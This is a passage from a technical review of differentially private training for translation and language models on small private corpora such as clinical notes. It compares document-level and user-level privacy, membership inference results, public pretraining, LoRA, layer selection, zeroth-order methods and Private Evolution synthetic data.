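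Noise cannot explain that last failure, because the calculated ratio at an epsilon of 3,130 is below 0.01. The researchers attribute it to unstable training on long sequences, which made the loss diverge. They also cite an estimate that, even without privacy, document-level translation needs at least four million training documents to beat sentence-level translation. Some of the quality lost by protecting documents therefore comes from the difficulty of learning from long texts, which would exist without privacy.

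The researchers first trained mLongT5 without privacy on public translations from WMT22, a later edition of the WMT benchmark, to give the document models a better start. They joined the WMT22 sentences into about 850,000 documents for each language pair. This improved the document models at every epsilon. On single sentences from business dialogue, the WMT22 model scored higher before any training on the private conversations than a document model trained on them without noise.

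The private conversations then added only what Vu and colleagues call a slight benefit. On MAIA at epsilon 10, the rescaled BERTScore was 0.088 with a standard deviation of 0.079, so the result depended heavily on chance. The Europarl results are also hard to interpret because WMT22 includes Europarl, so the supposedly public step may have trained on the protected speeches without noise.

The low scores on MAIA also exaggerate how badly the document models translate. Given a single sentence, these models often translated it and then repeated the translation until they reached the length limit. A perfect translation repeated so that it appears five times scores just under 20 BLEU, because most of its word sequences count as errors. The WMT22 model repeated its translations even before private training. The researchers say its privately trained version comes close to the sentence model once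 they clean up the output. Cutting off the repeats before scoring would have given a fairer comparison.

### Converting a sentence guarantee into a document guarantee

The hospital might hope to train with sentence-level privacy and then calculate what that guarantees for a whole document. The general group-privacy rule does this for k sentences by multiplying epsilon by k and delta by k × e^((k−1)ε). The longest business dialogue has 40 utterances. Starting from an epsilon of 1, its epsilon becomes 40, and delta grows by a factor of

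40 × e^39 ≈ 3.5 × 10^18

The conversion would turn a sentence-level delta of 10^-8 into about 35 billion. A delta of 1 or more provides no privacy guarantee, since no probability exceeds 1. To have a delta of 10^-8 after the conversion, the trainer would have to start with a sentence-level delta of about 3 × 10^-27. Vu and colleagues therefore reject this simple conversion, although their appendix says that group privacy can provide document-level protection.

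The general group-privacy rule has to cover every private method, so it greatly overestimates the privacy loss of DP-SGD. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, calculates that loss directly. Under Poisson sampling, the number of a dialogue's k sentences that land in a batch follows a binomial distribution, and each one shifts the gradient sum by at most the clipping norm C. Ganesh compares pure noise with noise shifted by C times that random number, then adds up the loss over all updates. The resulting epsilon is the smallest that can be guaranteed against an attacker who sees every update.

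In one example with 2,000 updates, a sampling rate of 0.01 and a σ of 1, standard software using the general rule gave an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more. Ganesh obtained finite values that grew almost in proportion to group size.

The exact conversion still gives a weak guarantee. When σ is large, μ grows in proportion to the number of sentences, so it rises from 0.196 for one sentence to 7.8 for 40. At a delta of 10^-8, a μ of 7.8 gives an epsilon of about 74. To reach an epsilon of 1 per dialogue, the trainer would need about 40 times as much noise, as if the corpus had 20,000/40 = 500 records.

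| Corpus | Utterances in the longest document | Effective records after conversion | Actual documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business dialogue | 40 | 500 | 670 |
| MAIA | 99 | 135 | 355 |
| Europarl | 313 | 4,646 | 143,706 |

Converting a sentence-level guarantee into a document-level one works less well than protecting documents directly, because the longest document determines how much noise all of them need. Trainers can reduce this loss by capping how many sentences they use from each document. But with any cap, the effective number of records by this measure never exceeds the number of documents.

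### Attacks on the translation models

Vu and colleagues also tested whether protecting documents makes membership inference less successful. Their attack flags a sentence and its reference translation as training data if the model's loss on the pair is below the average training loss.

On MAIA without differential privacy, the attack's advantage over guessing was about half as large against the document models as against the sentence model. Once DP-SGD added noise, the attack failed against the document models. On business dialogue without privacy, the attack's advantage was only 0.03 lower against the document model that began with WMT22 than against the sentence model. Europarl leaked little even without privacy.

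A second test measured the share of personal details in the sampled training sentences that appeared in sentences the attack had correctly flagged. The researchers used automatic software to find these details, which included names. For the MAIA sentence model, the share was about 0.80 without DP-SGD and 0.40 with it at epsilon 10. For the document models, it was below 0.25 without DP-SGD and zero with it.

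The attacker already had the sentences, so a share of 0.40 does not mean that anyone extracted 40% of the customers' details from the model. An attack that flagged 40% of all sentences at random would score the same. Some flagged sentences may also have had a low loss without being memorised, such as a greeting with a name in it, which a model may be able to translate by copying. Counting the personal details in wrongly flagged test sentences would show how much of the 0.40 reflects memorisation.

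Document models may have leaked less because they learned less. A model that repeats a speaker's name has a high loss on every sentence, whether or not that sentence was in the training data. The cut-off adds to this problem because it was the average loss of the sentence model trained without privacy. A document model's higher losses would rarely fall below that average, so the attack would flag almost nothing. The business dialogue result supports this explanation, since the document model that had learned to translate well leaked nearly as much as the sentence model when both were trained without noise.

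The attack also ignores the links between sentences, which are the reason for protecting whole conversations. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack would have to use these links. Suppose each sentence gives the attacker a weak clue, with bell curves 0.2 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker using one sentence detects about 1.7% of the people who are present. If the errors are independent, combining the clues from 40 sentences widens the gap to about 1.3 standard deviations and raises the detection rate to about 14%.

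*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether an attacker can tell that a person's writing was in the fine-tuning data. Clipping each example's gradient without adding noise made no difference to the attack, but limiting how much each person contributed did help. For artificial users planted in a news dataset, reducing the number of documents per user from 100 to five lowered the attack's score from 77% to almost 50%, the level of guessing.

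### Whose information a text contains

Protecting everything a person wrote may not protect that person's secrets, because other people can repeat them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing Alice's messages leaves Bob's question, and even removing their whole conversation leaves Bob's message to Charlie, which Alice never saw. The researchers also found a real email in which an Enron employee gave his wife's social security number to a colleague.

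Protecting each secret would solve this, but someone would first have to find every sentence that hints at it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train general language models only on text intended for the public. They accept that differential privacy still reduces risk, and that it suits data in which each person contributes one record about themselves, such as a diagnosis.

Clinical notes fall between these cases. A hospital's records link each note to a patient, so the hospital can group notes by patient more easily than a chat company can group gossip by the person it is about. But a note about an inherited disease reveals something about the patient's sister too, and she may never have visited the hospital.

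*It's My Data Too* (2025) handles such overlaps by assigning an example to several people at once, for instance to everyone on an email. The trainer then has to select examples so that no person is linked to more than a fixed number of them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the aim as keeping as many examples as possible within that limit. A small corpus can still lose much of its data this way. If four siblings' notes all mention their mother, a limit of one note per person leaves only one of the four.

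The unit of text that is protected varies in current practice. VaultGemma's training protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, made by splitting long documents and merging short ones, so one person's text can span several protected records. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* instead protects whole documents, to imitate a dataset in which each document belongs to a different person.

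### Private training for whole people

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compare two ways of protecting everything from one person:

- Example-level sampling caps the number of examples per person, runs ordinary DP-SGD on them, and uses the exact group calculation to set the noise.
- User-level sampling draws a random batch of people, averages the gradients of several examples from each person, and clips that average once. The accountant then treats each person as one record.

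Averaging helps if a person's examples differ from one another. Suppose 16 gradients have equal length and point in unrelated directions. Their average is a quarter as long as each of them, so the trainer can lower the clipping norm to a quarter without clipping the average, and the noise falls in proportion. If all 16 point the same way, the average is as long as each of them, and the clipping norm can't be lowered this way. In that case, Charles and colleagues expect example-level sampling to need no more noise than user-level sampling, though they have proved only a weaker version of this.

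They also fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on posts from the programming site StackOverflow and on news articles, using datasets with up to hundreds of thousands of users. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) report that both methods beat the model without fine-tuning and that user-level sampling usually did better. According to the 2024 paper, user-level sampling is significantly better when privacy is strong, but the 2025 article lists strong privacy on the news data as an exception.

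Ganesh and Charles recommend capping contributions at the median number of examples per person when using example-level sampling. A higher cap keeps more text but requires more noise for everyone.

### When there are few people

Adding people helps more than collecting more text from the same people. In *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that for several kinds of learning problem, the error due to privacy falls in proportion to the number of people, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples from each person. Halving this error therefore takes twice as many people or four times as much data per person. Simple methods benefit even less from extra samples. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) shows that when a standard method estimates how often different outcomes occur, the number of people that privacy requires stays the same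 however many samples each person provides.

By the square-root rule, MAIA's 355 conversations of about 38 sentences each would be equivalent to at most about 2,200 independent records, a sixth of the number of sentences. Fifty patients with 21 sentences each would be equivalent to at most about 230 records.

The best theoretical methods for user-level privacy may help less on real text, because they assume that everyone's data comes from the same distribution, so that different people's average gradients are close together. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested one such method in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. It adds less noise when most of these gradients agree and stops when they do not. The method could beat ordinary user-level training only if the gradients lay within about a tenth of the clipping norm of one another, but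 in the experiments they were about a full clipping norm apart.

The same study fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, protecting each sender, and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries, protecting each book. BookSum has 9,600 training records but only about 184 books. The table gives perplexity under user-level sampling. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

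| Epsilon | Enron (about 18,000 senders) | BookSum (about 184 books) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No privacy | 18.6 | 24.1 |

Raising epsilon from 0.5 to 8 closed about 40% of the gap to non-private training on Enron, but about 12% on BookSum. Even at epsilon 8, noise probably prevented the model from learning most of what it could have learned from the 184 books. Chua and colleagues do not report GPT-2's perplexity before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the privately trained models learned a little from the books or almost nothing. Converting an example-level guarantee gave perplexities within 0.2 of these results on both datasets.

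The Enron guarantee also covers only senders, so the employee's wife would have no protection of her own. The researchers removed forwarded emails because text from several people complicates the privacy calculation.

With so few people, a trainer may do better by learning much less from their data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses private data only to decide how much weight to give each of several public datasets. Its user-level version clips one gradient per person. With ten public datasets, the private step learns only ten numbers. For 50 patients at epsilon 1, the ratio of noise to the largest possible signal would be about 0.3, compared with 1,800 for training all of mT5-small. The hospital could learn privately that its notes resemble one medical corpus more than another, but this step could not teach the model an abbreviation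 that appears in none of the public datasets.

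## Public data and smaller private updates

The most useful public resource for a hospital with a thousand notes is a model that can already translate, because it has less to learn from the notes. Training fewer parameters also reduces the calculated noise, in one method by a factor of more than a thousand. But in tests on about a thousand text records, such methods changed accuracy by only a few points and sometimes lowered it.

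### Why the starting point matters

Suppose training has to move the parameters a distance D to reach the nearest values that work well. When the hospital trains all of mT5-small at epsilon 1, the total noise over the run is at least 83 times as large as the signal. Even if every gradient points straight at those values, the noise moves the parameters about 83D in a random direction while the gradients move them D.

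If public training halves D, the trainer can halve the learning rate and still reach good values, which also halves the drift. Making half as many updates at the original learning rate has the same effect, because each update then needs less noise. If the loss is quadratic around the good values, halving the drift cuts the loss it adds to a quarter. Public training uses none of the privacy budget.

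In private image classification, public data has raised accuracy a great deal:

| Private training images | Epsilon | Without the public data | With it | Public data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 8 | 39.4% | 88.5% | 4 billion web images |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1 | 60.9% | 97.8% | ImageNet |
| Oxford Pet, 3,680 | 1 | 72.2% | 83.2% | Generated pictures of each breed |

*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) quotes the 39.4% as the best ImageNet result without pretraining. Berrada and colleagues reached the 88.5%. Bao and Bindschaedler measured the other four figures while retesting published methods. The first two rows also use different networks, so public data does not explain the whole gain.

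Both Oxford Pet models began with general pretraining. The better one also trained on images from a text-to-image model, mixed with the private photographs. Adding these images helped most when privacy was strong, and at epsilon 8 it raised accuracy by only 1.2 points.

### From general text to medical text

General pretraining uses a broad collection of text. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of the field, notes that this text can come from a different domain than the private data and need not have labels. But mT5's pretraining did not include translation, so the model had to learn both how to translate and how to handle medical terms from the clinical pairs.

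Intermediate training on public parallel text would remove the first of these tasks. The hospital could train mT5 on public sentence pairs, or download a model already trained this way, such as NLLB-200. The evidence for small private datasets is encouraging but thin. It comes mainly from the WMT22 step, which improved document-level translation, and from extra training on receipts, which improved results on scanned forms.

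The model could then learn common drug names and diagnoses from public medical text, and mainly local abbreviations and habits from the private notes. To choose among public datasets, the trainer can use a method by Gu and colleagues, described by Bao and Bindschaedler. It compares the main directions of the gradients on the private data with those on each public dataset, and selects the public dataset with the closest directions. If the comparison uses the private notes, it must be counted against the privacy budget.

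Public data can help even when it doesn't resemble the private data, at least for images. Bao and Bindschaedler pretrained one CIFAR-10 classifier on satellite photographs and another on images generated by random processes, which show no real objects. After private training at epsilon 1, the classifiers reached 70.8% and 72.5% accuracy, respectively. Both results beat the 60.9% in the table, although pretraining on real photographs of everyday objects helped far more.

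### Medical images with natural-image pretraining

Berrada and colleagues tested whether public data helps when the private data looks very different from it. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million labelled photographs from ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on two collections of chest X-rays. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that the model scores an X-ray with a given finding higher than one without it, which is 50% for random guessing.

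| Dataset | X-rays | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |

Strong privacy lowered performance by less than five points on either dataset. At epsilon 8, AUC differed between patient groups by age, sex and race about as much as it did without privacy. This is reassuring because theory suggests private training can harm small groups most.

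These datasets are more than 200 times as large as the clinical corpus. At epsilon 1 and a delta of 10^-6, the ratio of whole-run noise to the largest possible signal is about 0.16 for CheXpert, compared with 83 for the hospital's data. The study shows that pretraining on photographs of animals and furniture can prepare a network for private medical training, but only when that training uses hundreds of thousands of medical images.

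### Objections to public pretraining

Tramèr and colleagues object first that text on the public web can still be sensitive. People post information for one purpose, such as contact details beside a research paper, and others post information about them without asking. A model pretrained on this text may repeat it, however small the epsilon used in fine-tuning, because the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Someone could therefore find her own details in the output of a model described as private.

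Public pretraining data can contain private information. One remedy is to pretrain on text that people wrote for publication or agreed to share. Another is to pretrain with differential privacy, as Google did with VaultGemma. Pretraining on images generated by random processes avoids the problem entirely but greatly reduces accuracy.

Public data helps most when it resembles the private data, but Bao and Bindschaedler point out that the closer the resemblance, the less plausible it is to assume that the public data needs no protection. Published case reports would suit the hospital well, but they describe real patients, who may not have expected their cases to be used to train a translation system.

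Tramèr and colleagues also argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate the benefit of public pretraining. All ten CIFAR-10 classes appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet already recognises cats and aeroplanes. Private training then mostly adapts the network to small, blurry pictures. Truly private data may be much less similar to the pretraining data. One large image model scored only 59.6% without fine-tuning on PCam, a two-class set of medical images.

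The chest X-ray results counter this objection well for large datasets, but whether it holds for small ones depends on the task. With 1,000 images at epsilon 1, Tobaben and colleagues' few-shot classifiers lost little accuracy on PCam but did poorly on house numbers.

Translation benchmarks have the same problem. The clinical corpus comes from public case reports, so a newer language model may have seen some of them in pretraining. A convincing test would need notes that have never been online. Tramèr and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from sensitive records that hospitals have released for research, such as MIMIC.

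Their last objection is that the best pretrained models are too large to run on people's own devices, so users must send private text to a company's servers. This matters less if the hospital can run a model of a few billion parameters on its own machines. In a later note, the researchers acknowledge growing interest in powerful small models.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. For example, some attention matrices in mT5-small are 384 × 512, so each contains 196,608 numbers. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with W + BA, where B is 384 × 8 and A is 8 × 512. Together, A and B contain only 7,168 numbers. DP-SGD then clips the gradients of only A and B and adds noise to them.

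Adapters of this size on every attention matrix would have about 700,000 parameters, which would cut the hospital's whole-run ratio at epsilon 1 from 83 to about 4. The number of updates and the largest effect of one record on the gradient sum would stay the same. Training the adapters would also add no noise to the stored values for words that do not occur in the notes. But the model could adjust each matrix in only eight independent directions, and could not change the stored values for any word.

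*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with other methods on 1,024 training records. The comparison used a delta of 10^-5 and four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on whether a sentence follows from another, and one on whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives the average accuracy.

| What the trainer updates | RoBERTa-large, epsilon 1 | RoBERTa-large, epsilon 10 | OPT-350M, epsilon 1 | OPT-350M, epsilon 10 |
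|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 73.0% | 75.1% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| LoRA | 71.3% | 76.0% | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Attention layers | 73.5% | 74.6% | 58.4% | 65.0% |
| 15 selected layers | 74.5% | 76.4% | 60.3% | 69.2% |

LoRA did worse than training all parameters at epsilon 1, where less noise should have helped most. It had also done worse on small sets of scanned forms. The length of the noise vector evidently does not predict these results well.

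Training all of RoBERTa-large's parameters on 1,024 records at epsilon 1 gives a whole-run ratio of about 69, close to the hospital's 83. The model still correctly classified 93.0% of film reviews as positive or negative. As with images, a high ratio did not prevent learning when the pretrained model was already well suited to the task.

In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve LoRA on a larger dataset by using a trained controller to adjust each adapter's clipping norm and the overall noise level during fine-tuning. They report an average gain of 5.6% over seven other methods on about 73,000 hospital records, converted from a table to text. However, the controller uses gradient and loss statistics measured before noise is added. Their privacy accounting covers the noise levels the controller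 sets but not what those settings reveal about the data, so the true epsilon may be higher than reported.

### Choosing which layers to train

The last row of the table shows the method that Sha and colleagues propose. It works in four steps:

1. A commercial language model writes sample texts from a general prompt, such as a request for a film review.
2. Each private record votes for the sample it most resembles. The trainer adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular samples and labels them with a second noisy vote.
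3. The trainer briefly trains each layer by itself on these samples, while disturbing the updates in the most harmful direction by about as much as the privacy noise would. The layers with the best accuracy on held-out samples rank highest.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the top 15 layers privately on the real records.

Training only some layers adds noise to fewer parameters, but choosing those layers uses part of the privacy budget. In RoBERTa-large, 15 of the 24 layers hold a little over half of the parameters, so training only those 15 shortens the noise vector by about a quarter. Voting on which layers to train uses an epsilon of 0.3. If the total is 1, only 0.7 remains for training, and every trained parameter needs about 40% more noise. The two effects almost cancel, so any gain at epsilon 1 has to come from keeping noise out of the layers it would damage most.

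The measured gain at epsilon 1 is small: the method beat the best alternative by 1.0 point on RoBERTa-large and 0.4 points on OPT-350M. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs. On three of the four tasks, every score is a multiple of 0.1%, which suggests a test set of 1,000 examples. A score of 76% on such a test has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Some gains at weaker privacy are harder to attribute to chance. At epsilon 5, for example, OPT-350M improved from 47.5% to 54.4% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

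Training only a poorly chosen set of layers can give worse results than training the whole model. When the researchers ranked layers using ordinary random noise instead of the most harmful disturbance, RoBERTa-large scored 67.1% on the same task at epsilon 1, compared with 76.3% when they trained the whole model.

Part of the benefit could also come from the sample texts. At epsilon 5, training first on the samples and then privately with LoRA reached 81.9%, and restricting LoRA to the selected layers raised this to only 82.4%. The method may work less well on the hospital's notes, which are specialised and full of jargon. Sha and colleagues warn that the commercial model may not write suitable samples for such text.

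### Training in a few directions

Subspace fine-tuning shrinks the private update much more than LoRA does. In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model briefly and save its parameters at regular intervals. They then use a standard matrix calculation to find the 32 directions that best describe how the parameters changed. In the second stage, they keep only the part of each record's gradient that lies in those directions, clip it, add noise to the 32 resulting numbers and convert them back into a full update.

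With 32 directions, the hospital's whole-run ratio at epsilon 1 would fall from 83 to about 0.03. But the model could not learn anything that requires movement in another direction, such as a rare term that hardly affected the first stage.

The directions are hard to find without exposing the private data. The table below gives RoBERTa-base's accuracy at epsilon 4. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another.

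| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subspace result | 93.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| Directions found privately | 78.9% | 86.0% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 88.8% | 88.9% | 80.5% | 43.3% |
| All parameters | 75.9% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 33.5% |

When the first stage used an epsilon of 3 and the second an epsilon of 1, most of the gain disappeared. The method then did worse than LoRA on every task. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, it did hardly better than random guessing.

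Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend finding the directions on public data. With directions from IMDB, the model scored 90.1% on SST-2, and with directions from SST-2 it scored 90.9% on IMDB. Both scores were one or two points higher than LoRA's, but both datasets are film reviews. The hospital would need a public translation corpus that moves the model in the same directions as its own notes.

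The paper is unclear about which directions produced its main results, which are better than the results with borrowed directions. The second stage starts from the parameters the first stage reached, so if the first stage trained on the private records without noise, the finished model would contain unprotected information about those records and the stated epsilon would be wrong.

The comparison with training all parameters is also doubtful. That baseline reached only 75.9% accuracy with about 67,000 SST-2 reviews at epsilon 4, whereas a larger version of RoBERTa reached 93.0% with 1,024 reviews at epsilon 1 in the layer-selection study. Such a wide gap suggests that the baseline was trained with poor settings. The smallest training set in the subspace experiments has 25,000 records, so it is unknown whether the subspace method helps with 1,000 records.

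### Adding noise to a single number

Zeroth-order training needs no gradients. It estimates how the loss slopes by comparing the model's errors at two nearby points. Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*, use this to reduce what has to be private in each update to one number. An update works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random direction v, with one normally distributed number for each parameter.
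2. For each record, calculate the loss after moving the parameters slightly along v and after moving them slightly the other way. Divide the difference by the distance between the two points, in units of v.
3. Clip each record's result to between −C and C, add up the results, and add one draw of noise.
4. Divide by the batch size, multiply by v and the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

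If a note's loss is 2.304 at one point and 2.300 at the other, 0.002 away, its slope is 2. Clipping with C = 1 reduces the slope to 1. Only the sum of the clipped slopes depends on the private notes, since v is random.

The noise in the update still depends on the number of parameters because of the multiplication by v. For 300 million parameters, v has a length of about 17,000, which gives the noise the same length as in DP-SGD with the same settings. The average signal is no larger than in DP-SGD, so the hospital's ratio would still be at least 83.

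Each update also introduces a new error because it measures the slope in only one of 300 million possible directions. More updates would cover more directions but require more noise in each measurement. At epsilon 1 on the clinical corpus, the noise would be as large as the clipping limit with about 44,000 updates. As with DP-SGD, the method can work only if the loss depends on far fewer directions than the model has parameters.

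The method saves memory because the computer never has to store a gradient for each record. Tang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to DP-SGD at the same epsilon and delta. Their method does better than DP-SGD when delta is zero. That setting requires a different kind of noise, which harms long lists of numbers more than single numbers.

*Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Methods for Scalable Large Language Model Finetuning* (2024) reports that a straightforward way of adding privacy noise left a model's output almost indistinguishable from random noise. The paper's method instead trains in stages and updates only the directions that seem important, which it chooses without private data. *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of zeroth-order methods, the random directions do not protect privacy by themselves.

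DPZero is also a zeroth-order method. Its tests on 1,000 examples do not show whether the approach can teach a model to translate.

### Noise that partly cancels

DP-SGD draws fresh noise for every update. A trainer can instead correlate the noise, so that later draws cancel part of the earlier ones. Google trained its Spanish keyboard model with correlated noise.

Suppose a run has two updates, and the trainer adds noise z₁ to the first and z₂ − ½z₁ to the second, so that half of z₁ has cancelled by the end. Because an attacker can exploit the correlation between the two noise terms, the trainer has to increase the noise somewhat to keep the same μ. After this increase, the finished model has 12% less noise than with independent draws if each record takes part in only one update, but about 1% more if each record takes part in both.

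A small dataset is like the second case, since the clinical run uses each pair about 30 times. The limit is clearest when every update uses every record, because one record can then shift the sum of T updates by up to TC, and hiding that shift at a given μ takes noise of at least TC/μ. Independent noise already meets this minimum. Correlated noise could make the model less noisy partway through training, which might help a little, but it could not bring the final ratio below 83. It helps more when the dataset is so large that each record is used only once or a few times, or when the trainer cannot draw batches at random.

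### Which improvements survived retesting

Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 methods. Four failed to deliver their full gains in new settings: two new ways of clipping, an extra normalisation layer, and fine-tuning only the first and last layers. The seven that succeeded included large batches with high noise, better layer order, pretraining on randomly generated images, and averaging the gradients of several altered copies of an image before clipping.

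The accuracy gain from using altered copies of the training images can shrink as privacy gets stronger. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 6.1 points at epsilon 8, 3.3 points at epsilon 1 and 0.2 points at epsilon 0.1. Combining methods often failed to improve accuracy, and some combinations lowered it.

The study also compared ways of fine-tuning part of a pretrained network, without giving the epsilon for this comparison. Ordering the results by the amount of data per class reveals a pattern:

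| Dataset | Training images per class | Last layer only | Last layer, normalisation layers and 1% of other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 2,160 | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 1,290 | 67.8% | 71.8% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 220 | 67.9% | 42.9% |
| Oxford Pet | 100 | 73.9% | 42.3% |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 95 | 80.7% | 42.6% |

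Training only the last layer scored a few points lower where each class had plenty of images and at least 25 points higher where each class had few. Bao and Bindschaedler call last-layer training the only choice that performed well throughout. They still count the method in the right-hand column among the seven successes because it did well on the datasets from its original paper.

This advice does not apply directly to translation. Because mT5-small has a large vocabulary, its last layer has roughly 128 million parameters, and training that layer alone would lower the hospital's ratio from 83 to only about 54.

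The study covered only images and did not retest LoRA, layer selection, subspace training or zeroth-order methods on text. The paper gives a rule of thumb that confirming a gain as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about 16 paired runs. By that rule, if results with 1,024 records have a standard deviation of one point, it would take about 16 paired runs to confirm the one-point advantage of layer selection on RoBERTa-large at epsilon 1.

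## Synthetic text, private prompting and pooled corpora

Instead of running DP-SGD on its thousand notes, the hospital could use them to select artificial texts, show the notes to a language model as examples, or train jointly with other hospitals. Only joint training directly addresses the shortage of records. Selecting texts adds noise to far fewer numbers than training does, but it cannot teach a model a term that no candidate text contains. The hospital could also leave its notes out of training and use a good public model, which might translate better than a privately trained one.

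### How Private Evolution selects text

Private Evolution replaces training with repeated rounds of noisy voting, similar to the vote that Sha and colleagues used to pick sample texts. Researchers first used the method for images. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text in a version called Aug-PE, which works like this:

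1. A language model writes a pool of candidate texts from a general prompt, such as a request for a medical abstract.
2. An embedding model converts every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Each private record votes for the candidate closest to it.
3. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to every candidate's vote count and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts.
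4. The language model rewrites the survivors, for example by paraphrasing them. The survivors and their rewrites form the next pool.

After about ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the trainer can use the final texts to train any model without further privacy loss.

One record adds one vote to one count in each round, so T rounds with noise of standard deviation σ give μ = √T/σ. At epsilon 1 and a delta of 10^-8, ten rounds need a σ of about 16 votes. This σ doesn't depend on the number of records N, so the noise as a share of all votes falls in proportion to 1/N, as it does in DP-SGD. But voting adds noise to only one number per candidate, while DP-SGD adds it to one per parameter.

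The number of candidates therefore matters a lot. Suppose 1,000 notes vote, and all the votes are split equally among the half of the candidates that resemble the notes.

| | 50 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for each relevant candidate | 40 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 16 | 16 |
| Chance that a relevant candidate outranks an irrelevant one | 96% | 53% |

With 1,000 candidates, the selection is little better than chance. With 50 it works, but the hospital gets only about 25 useful texts. The language model can write more variants of them without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the variants will all resemble those 25.

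Real votes are less evenly spread. *PE-means* (2026) notes that the counts can be quite sparse, and a candidate with 100 votes would stand out even in a pool of 1,000. Common content can therefore survive while rare content disappears. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, show that the usual ways of choosing survivors can miss a constant fraction of the groups in a dataset, even when the groups are clearly separate. They propose a selection rule that covers every group, but their proof requires the smallest group to have on the order of

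λ^(1/4) × √(N ln(1.25/δ)/ε)

records, where λ describes how many directions the rewrites vary in. With a λ of 15, in line with their measurements on text generators, this comes to about 280 of the hospital's 1,065 notes, leaving out constant factors. A rare disease would fall far short.

For data without clear groups, their bound on the distance between the synthetic and private texts is proportional to 1/(εN)^(1/k), where k is a second measure of dimension. If k is also 15, halving the bound at the same ε takes about 33,000 times as many records.

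### How much the private votes contribute

Xie and colleagues tested Aug-PE on 8,396 peer reviews of machine-learning papers. They trained classifiers on 2,000 synthetic reviews to predict each paper's research area and the reviewer's rating:

| Training data for the classifier | Research area (12 options) | Rating (5 options) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 texts, no private reviews used | 36.4% | 42.0% |
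| GPT-3.5 texts from Aug-PE, epsilon 1 | 41.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-3.5 texts from Aug-PE, no noise | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| Real reviews with DP-SGD, epsilon 1 | 30.5% | 32.0% |
| Real reviews, no privacy | 65.1% | 50.8% |

Aug-PE clearly beat DP-SGD, which produced classifiers that always gave the most common answer. But most of Aug-PE's accuracy came from GPT-3.5 rather than the private reviews. Private data contributed even less on medical text. With 75,316 abstracts and an epsilon of 1, private votes raised a small model's next-word accuracy from 29.7% to 30.1%. Training on the real abstracts without privacy gave 43.5%.

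The best result on a very small text dataset comes from *Contrastive Private Data Synthesis via Weighted Multi-PLM Fusion* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, WASP, uses 100 private texts at an epsilon of 4. Each private text votes for its eight nearest synthetic candidates, with weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and separately for the eight furthest. WASP then prompts six language models with examples of good and bad candidates to write new ones. On six classification tasks, it beat a method that uses no private texts by 0.5 to 10 percentage points.

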